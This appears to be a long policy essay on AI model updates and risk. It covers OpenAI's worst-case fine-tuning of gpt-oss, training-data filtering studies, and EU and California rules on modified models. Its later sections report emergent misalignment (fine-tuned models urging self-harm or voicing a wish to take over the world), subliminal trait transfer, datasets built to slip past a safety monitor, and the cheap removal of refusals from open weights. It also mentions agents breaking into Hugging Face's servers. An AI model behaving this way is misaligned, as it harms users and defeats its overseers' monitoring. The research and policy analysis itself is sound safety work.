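The margin for gpt-oss should probably be smaller than a ninefold gain in effective compute over two years. That figure follows from Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements after pre-training multiply effective compute by 3 each year. But some of those improvements work only on stronger models, and gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, unlike the base model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. New harnesses could still help, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

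Attackers can also simply try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect on professional hacking puzzles with the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the success rate of one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts and *α* reflects how much the attempts overlap. If *p* is 10 percent and *α* is 1, a hundred attempts are independent and success is almost certain. If *α* is 0.5, they are worth only ten independent attempts, and the chance of success is about 65 percent. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that solving 75 percent of the puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. That many failures would probably expose an intruder on a live network, but they would matter much less to someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer.

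The margin may not have to last long, because attackers will presumably prefer newer models when they are better. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that, by 2026, Moonshot was claiming its open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed some leading closed models on certain tasks. This makes gpt-oss less important, but there must then be a margin for Kimi K3 too.

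Outsiders can't check OpenAI's margin because the company has not published its threshold. METR asked for clear criteria for High and considered this the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them. METR also noted that o3 was close to High and had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model that scores below o3 may therefore still be close to the threshold.

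The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High. He still thought the release made the world safer on balance. The 25 percent figure is one person's judgement, but a one-in-four chance of having misclassified a model is considerable when the release cannot be undone.

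### Whether the tests measured the right harm

Most of the biology tests covered harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills to dangerous work, so good scores don't show that a novice could carry out an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step, since an attacker would also have to obtain materials and build, test and release the agent. She adds that it is very hard to test the risk from beginning to end. A model might also help in ways that a laboratory quiz wouldn't measure, for instance by motivating someone to attempt an attack.

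The tests were also fairly small. TroubleshootingBench compared models with experts on 52 questions. If those questions are a random sample of the problems a laboratory might face, a score near the 36.4 percent expert mark has a margin of error of about 13 points. The cyber ranges were too hard, unlike the tests that had become too easy for Mythos Preview. Every model scored zero without hints, so the results couldn't show whether fine-tuning had brought gpt-oss closer to success.

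OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models instead measures how much this release would add to existing risk. If attackers can already download a model that is almost as capable, releasing another adds little risk. David Manheim, another researcher Mowshowitz quotes, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be much more useful to attackers than what was already available.

This baseline rises whenever any developer releases a better open-weight model, so small advances can add up, like the fifteen updates in the section on retest triggers. Mowshowitz raised this concern about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning in their paper and recommended judging absolute risk as well, which OpenAI did through its High threshold. That threshold protects against a series of small advances only if it stays fixed.

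### Open-weight releases in 2026

At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has adopted the approach. It released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 and a smaller version two weeks later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

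NVIDIA's page on Inkling mentions tests of "refusal-suppressed variants", meaning versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests. These tests measure what the model can already do, but testers must train it further in a dangerous subject to find out how much capability an attacker could add. The results of the two kinds of test can differ widely, although removing refusals accounted for much of gpt-oss's gain in biology.

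Thinking Machines used a relative baseline, as OpenAI did, but said that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability was "important but not sufficient" for a safe release. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Each open model can therefore help developers build the next one and also make the next one look less risky by comparison.

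The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not cover open ones. RAND researchers tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable to frontier models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. The RAND finding supports OpenAI's decision to ignore refusals when estimating the worst case, and suggests that a developer who skips the fine-tuning test leaves out the version that attackers are most likely to use.

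Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies urged policymakers in July not to prohibit open weights. A government can use a worst-case test to estimate how capable an attacker's version would be, but it still has to weigh that against what defenders would lose without open weights.

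### When the weights stay private

A company can let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads training examples, and the company runs the training and hosts the result. The company can choose which models to offer, screen the examples, test the finished model and watch how people use it. It can also shut the model down, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

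Screening the training data can miss harmful changes because examples that look harmless individually can change a model in harmful ways when it learns from them together. Testing the finished model would catch some of these changes, but providers would have to test many customers' models. At the $5,000 per ability assumed in the section on GPT-4o, testing 10,000 customised models for a single dangerous ability would cost $50 million. A provider could save money by testing mainly models whose training data involves risky subjects or whose scores have risen sharply.

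Thinking Machines lets customers train Inkling through its paid service, Tinker, or download the weights and train it themselves. Because the weights are available, checks on Tinker can't stop a determined attacker with enough hardware, though they may stop a careless one. For more dangerous models, Thinking Machines suggests a gradual release that could begin with monitored access or hosted fine-tuning before the weights are made public. A few months of hosted fine-tuning would also give a developer some evidence of how far outsiders can improve the model, which OpenAI had to guess for gpt-oss.

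Closed models need worst-case tests too, particularly if customers can fine-tune them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning gpt-oss before release. But in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he said OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, did not do it, and later removed the promise.

OpenAI sometimes gives outsiders a version with fewer safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a variant with no biological safeguards, which show what the model can do before any further training. SecureBio also tested an early variant without the model's usual filters and found that it rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If testers had found the same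 weakness a month after the release, OpenAI could still have replaced the model on its own servers. With gpt-oss, it could only have published a safer version and hoped people would switch.

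## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous material out of the training data

OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss measured what attackers could add to a finished model. A developer can make such additions harder by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that anyone who wants the model to know that subject has to teach it from the beginning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on larger models than other open research had used at the time. The team, mainly from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models without text on biology relevant to weapons, then tried to add the missing knowledge.

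### Filtering the data and attacking the model

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the pre-training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small classifier labeled each flagged document as either dangerous or ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

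The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.4 percent of the pre-training set. The milder version used the classifier only for the last phase of training, where it removed about 5 percent of documents instead of 9.4 percent. Every model, filtered or not, had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, while random guessing scores 25 percent. To reduce such shortcuts, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that second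 version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The attack fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The models were still substantially resistant at the end, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps. One of these methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same text did not increase their knowledge of the missing subject.

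Running ten thousand steps takes little computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. In the formula from the first section, filtering lowers *L*, the most that capability can rise for each unit of change.

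### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Safety training after pre-training often leaves a model's underlying abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes the argument that such training adds a "wrapper" of new behaviour around those abilities.

Suppose a model knows 10,000 facts about a subject and its developer trains it not to reveal them. If the suppression works like a single switch, training on a few examples can flip it and bring back thousands of facts the examples never mentioned. If the model never learned the facts, an attacker needs text that contains them, or enough of them for the model to infer the rest. The switch explanation also fits the experiments on password-locked models, in which training on a few good answers often restored an entire hidden ability.

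*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference in models with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. When the researchers suppressed biology knowledge after training, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology restored it to the level of an ordinary model. When they filtered biology out before training, the same recovery took 85 to 92 million tokens. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7-billion-token dataset, or about 137 million tokens, so an attacker had to repeat more than 60 percent of the original biology training.

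In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reported a far less encouraging result for filtering alone. They removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, the model predicted the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Study | Weights | What the attacker had to recover | Tokens needed after suppression | Tokens needed after filtering documents |
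|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Prediction of Wikipedia text on biology | 13 million | 85–92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 150,000, with filtering as well | 100,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answers to test questions | Usually several hundred steps or fewer | Still resistant at 305 million |

Much of the gap probably comes from what counted as recovery. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, while the attacker trained the filtered model on the same kind of papers that the test used. A model can quickly pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning much medicine. So a rule that required "300 million tokens of resistance" would mean little unless it also specified the test, the attacker's data and the level of recovery.

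Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and the model's general performance changed little. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information about the forbidden subject to their models' training, but this often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how the subject's terms relate to each other.

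### When the prompt supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract in this way, even though it was weak against fine-tuning, so each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination of methods withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

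O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can simply read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, but less so when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine information from them, a task that would otherwise take a person a great deal of work and expertise.

Researchers are also making models better at finding information they lack. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learns during pre-training to look up missing information. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), small reasoning models learn to ask another model a short question about a missing fact, without sharing the original problem. With tools like these, the information available to the whole system can change even when the weights are frozen, just as Astra's score could.

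Reasoning alone is a weaker substitute. A model can work out a forgotten formula from other mathematics, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. A model that reasons well might still need fewer facts, because it can rule out possibilities and plan its own tests. The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this, since O'Brien and colleagues' models answered single questions and had no training in extended reasoning.

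### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude method, because it can miss a few dangerous sentences in a mostly harmless article and discard useful chemistry along with dangerous material. Even small fragments can teach a model something. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, learned some basic French from scattered French quotations.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to flag individual tokens. During training, they either skipped the learning step for flagged tokens or replaced them with a placeholder. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford instead removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

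They measured the effect as an equivalent loss of training computation, much as Davidson and colleagues measured compute-equivalent gains. With the placeholder method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and kept its performance in other subjects.

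Token filtering also held up better against fine-tuning. To restore medical knowledge, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a common suppression method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, the token-filtered model was better than the unfiltered one at learning to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could easily tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

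### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Every filter depends on good labels, which are hard to produce for billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues note that the Deep Ignorance classifier could catch 98 percent of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44 percent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. They tried instead to confine what the model learned about the dangerous subject to a part of the network that they could delete afterwards.

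In their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other processing units in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only these parts. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens, the same as after the strictest filtering. The method made the model learn other subjects about 5 or 6 percent more slowly.

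*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. The main model had 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Text on virology always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. One training run produced five versions of the model, each with different knowledge. Filtering would have required a separate run for each version. All five closely matched the equivalent models trained on filtered data.

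Modules worked better than filters when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data, the filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training. With modules, the figure was 60 percent. Once a module begins to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled text on that subject too. Much of what helps a model predict any technical text is general knowledge of language, which helps explain why even the figure for modules is as high as 60 percent.

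With modules, rule-writers would also need to list which ones are turned on. A provider could turn on the virology module for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else without any training or change to the stored weight file, so a hash of that file would be the same in both cases. A developer could also delete the module before publishing the model, and outsiders would then have to rebuild the missing knowledge.

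### From small models to frontier models

So far, filtering seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with model size, and Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the evidence for the largest models is limited. Roland and colleagues trained each model of 2 billion weights or more only once, and their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens. They also didn't test whether later stages such as instruction training would break down the separation between modules.

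There are good reasons to doubt that the trend will continue indefinitely. Larger models learn more from each example. They also train on more text, so the same filter lets through more dangerous material. A filter that catches 98 percent of dangerous tokens leaves 20 million in a dataset that contains a billion of them, and 200 million in a dataset ten times the size. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples a search tool returns. They also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover what had been filtered out.

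Rathi and Radford say most frontier developers use basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering harmful content gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account, although it describes an experiment rather than the training of a commercial model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed one-third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model showed no significant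 loss on other tests.

The experiment also showed that a filter is hard to judge in advance. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done best at sorting artificial documents, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on the real data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

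An outsider can't tell from a model's weights which documents its developer left out of the training data, but fine-tuning offers an indirect check. If the model becomes proficient in a supposedly excluded subject after a few examples, its developer probably suppressed the knowledge instead of excluding it. Slow progress is decent evidence that the knowledge was never there, although a better attack might still find it.

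### Emergent misalignment

A regulator could also restrict the data used in each update and approve any fine-tuning set that contained nothing dangerous. This should work reasonably well for specialised facts, because a model has to learn them from some source. It works much less well for inclinations, because a model's behaviour can change in ways that don't appear in the training examples.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Later researchers got similar results by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. When users asked about unrelated subjects, some of these models gave answers that recommended self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

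*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets three conditions for the effect. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training data, the bad content in the answers must also lie outside that subject, and the change can't simply be a loss of ability. This excludes models that give wrong answers because fine-tuning damaged them and models that insert insecure code everywhere.

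Fine-tuning data need not be malicious to produce misaligned answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Each model answered each of eight open questions from Betley and colleagues' work 150 times, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned (54 of 918). After training on scatological preferences, 4.5 percent were (47 of 1,039). An earlier study of models trained on deliberately bad code had found about 4 percent.

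The effect is also erratic. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, with 18 percent of its answers misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, and the effect appeared once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. The effect was easy to reverse in one case, where 35 training steps on correct health information cut the rate of misalignment to 0.5 percent.

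An inspector could easily sample enough of such a dataset. If a quarter of the examples are bad, a random sample of 20 will miss them all only about 0.3 percent of the time. Recognising a bad example is harder. For a benchmark called *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers made ten datasets, each with 1,000 examples that illustrated a specific kind of bad behaviour but passed an automated safety monitor.

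The outcome depends on the model as well as the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Approving a dataset for one model would therefore give a regulator limited grounds for approving it for another.

### Subliminal learning

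Even a perfect reader of the training data can miss some influences. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes became obsessed with cats too.

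According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student model chose "cat" in 3.1 percent of its answers before training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, and in 91.1 percent afterward. A control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose "cat" in 2.9 percent of its answers, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

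Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. If it is an artefact of LoRA (the small trained add-ons described earlier), as has been claimed, it is less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites one group that found the effect only with certain training algorithms and another that produced it without them. Evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the hidden pattern has no meaning a reader could recognise and comes from peculiarities of the teacher's weights.

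A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* notes that later experiments also transferred misalignment. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions a related method that transfers a bias without generating any new text, so the teacher doesn't always have to write the data. Such transfers matter because developers often train one model on another's answers, as DeepSeek did when it made R1. Even if an inspector removed every objectionable answer, the dataset could still carry the teacher's inclinations.

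### Approving an update by inspecting its data

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning concern what models are inclined to do. A student model can pick up a preference for cats from number sequences, but the experiments don't show it acquiring a body of technical knowledge that way, so they don't undermine the case for removing dangerous facts from a dataset. But harmless data can also improve a model's skills. DeepSeek's training questions for R1-Zero would have passed an inspection for dangerous content, and they made the model much better at mathematics.

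Data inspection therefore can't replace tests of the finished model. Some of those tests need only a few answers. If 5.9 percent of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 50 will include at least one misaligned answer about 95 percent of the time. But evaluators would have to ask about subjects far from the training data, because a coding model tested only on code could pass while giving terrible advice on other subjects.

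Besides reading a dataset, inspectors could study how it affects the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified an internal signal associated with a "toxic persona". This signal increased as the share of bad training examples rose, even while tests still measured no misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that, for some forms of subliminal learning, the weight changes the data would cause contain a detectable trace of the teacher's bias. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and the second also requires knowing which bias to look for.

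## Legal definitions of a changed model: the EU's one-third rule and US medical devices

Even with good evidence about an update, regulators need a legal test for whether the updated product is still the one they approved. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has such a test for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. The test depends on which changes the provider planned for when it first assessed the system. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, EU officials look at how much computation the change used. US regulators let medical device manufacturers get future updates approved in advance.

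### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a different company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

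Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these definitions to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

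Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It might use the vendor's settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist, changing the risks but not the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one that predicts much better. In each case, the classification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment means fewer new ones later.

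This test covers more kinds of change than a limit on weights or computation would. Schnurr recommends official guidance on changes to the model, its tools and system prompt, its safeguards, and the people who oversee it. That list would include the harness, which a frozen-weights rule leaves out. But a test based on consequences is harder to check than one based on a measurement, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. The test also does not aim to limit capability, so a provider could greatly improve a system without a new assessment if it had planned the improvement and the system still met the requirements.

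### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It did not change the definition of substantial modification. In Article 3, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size.

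The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Until then, most providers have no assessed baseline to measure a modification against.

The Omnibus also clarified a transitional frozen-design rule. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. After a significant design change, the provider must comply fully, including by carrying out a conformity assessment.

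This spares companies from having to reassess every old product at once. But the provider never had to assess the frozen version under the Act, and freezing a design helps safety mainly when someone has first checked that the design is safe. A company that began selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2030 with the same flaws, while a competitor that significantly redesigned its own tool in 2028 to remove those flaws would have to meet all the new requirements.

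### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

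The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat the company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original training computation.

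For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 by the estimate in the section on R1-Zero. A company could therefore use almost that much computation to modify the 10²⁵-operation model without crossing the threshold.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 4 percent as much computation as V3's pre-training, which is also far below one-third. An outside company could have done that training eight times without becoming a provider under the computation test.

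Modifiers may not know how much computation the original model took. If they also can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Computation that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training computation, or enough to estimate it | More than one-third of that amount |
| Only that it is a model with systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
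| Only that it is another general-purpose model | More than about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The fixed thresholds can be much stricter. For example, a company might use 10²³ operations to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek has published enough to estimate V3's training computation, so the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and the company is far below it. If DeepSeek had published nothing, the threshold would have been 3.3 × 10²² and the same fine-tuning would have made the company a provider. The legal result can depend on how much the original developer disclosed, even when the modified model is identical.

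A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risk.

### Why the Commission chose computation

Companies need to know in advance whether they will become providers, and the European Commission considers training computation reasonably easy to estimate. It also wanted to avoid burdening the many European businesses that adapt existing models. Its *General FAQ* says that those who modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

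The Commission expects that a modification above the one-third compute threshold will significantly change the model, use a significant amount of data, and alter the model's systemic risk in ways the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee. It calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability and says it may change its approach. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

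The EU made the threshold relative to the computation used to train the original model because the same training takes more computation on a larger model. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 10 billion weights on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training one with 100 billion weights on the same text takes ten times as many. Under a fixed limit, the second would count as a bigger change only because the model was bigger.

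For ordinary fine-tuning, the model's size then cancels out, so the one-third rule becomes a limit on new data. V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule allows almost 5 trillion more. The smallest fine-tuning run mentioned in the first section needed only 1,000 examples.

California's legislature set a fixed compute threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that under the bill's final version, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute is 30 percent of the original's training compute if the original was trained with 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the EU's one-third. If the original was trained with 10²⁷, it is only 3 percent, while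 the EU's threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁶.

The best argument for thresholds of this kind, made in the Institute for Law & AI's paper, is that regulators can measure and verify computation and developers can predict it before training starts. But the paper also warns that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models below any given threshold. A legal limit also gives companies a reason to stay just under it.

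R1-Zero illustrates a more basic problem with the one-third rule. The Commission is probably right that a modification using a third of the original computation will change a model significantly, but modifications using much less can too. The rule therefore fails the condition that small changes have small effects.

Several companies could also split the additional training between them. Suppose one adds training worth 30 percent of the original computation and publishes the result, and two more do the same in turn. Together they have added 90 percent, but if the Commission counts each modification separately, none of them becomes a provider.

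These objections matter less if the aim is to decide who does the paperwork. A small company that teaches a model to write insurance letters shouldn't have to produce the same documentation as a frontier lab. Under the Commission's reasoning, the original developer also remains responsible for risks from smaller modifications, at least where it could have foreseen them. This is sensible because the original developer knows the model best, and it gives developers a reason to run worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. But nobody is clearly responsible for an improvement that the original developer could not have foreseen and that took the modifier very little compute.

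The Commission could in principle argue that an outsider's version of R1-Zero was a new model, even at 4 percent of the original computation. The one-third threshold is only an indicator of whether a model has changed significantly. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But by arguing this, the Commission would lose much of the predictability that made computation an attractive measure, and it would first have to find out that the model had improved.

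### Updates by the original developer

The one-third threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises. For that developer, the Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run and to remain the same model whatever the developer later does to it, before or after release. By this definition, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero are legally one model, because both came from V3-Base.

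The developer still has duties as the model changes. It must keep the documentation current. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties apply even if each update is small, but the guidelines set no threshold of change that requires a full new assessment.

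The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially weakened that explanation. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, if these materially change what the model can do. When a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

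The Code therefore covers both the kind of training that produced R1-Zero and the kind of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score. Its weak point is that "materially" has no numerical threshold, so a developer has to judge how much an update matters before deciding whether to do the full assessment.

DeepSeek might not have faced these duties for R1-Zero even if it had signed. V3's pre-training and the later reinforcement learning together used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Once it knows about a model trained with less compute, the Commission can also designate it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

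### California's "substantially modified" models

After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ has therefore made a frontier model.

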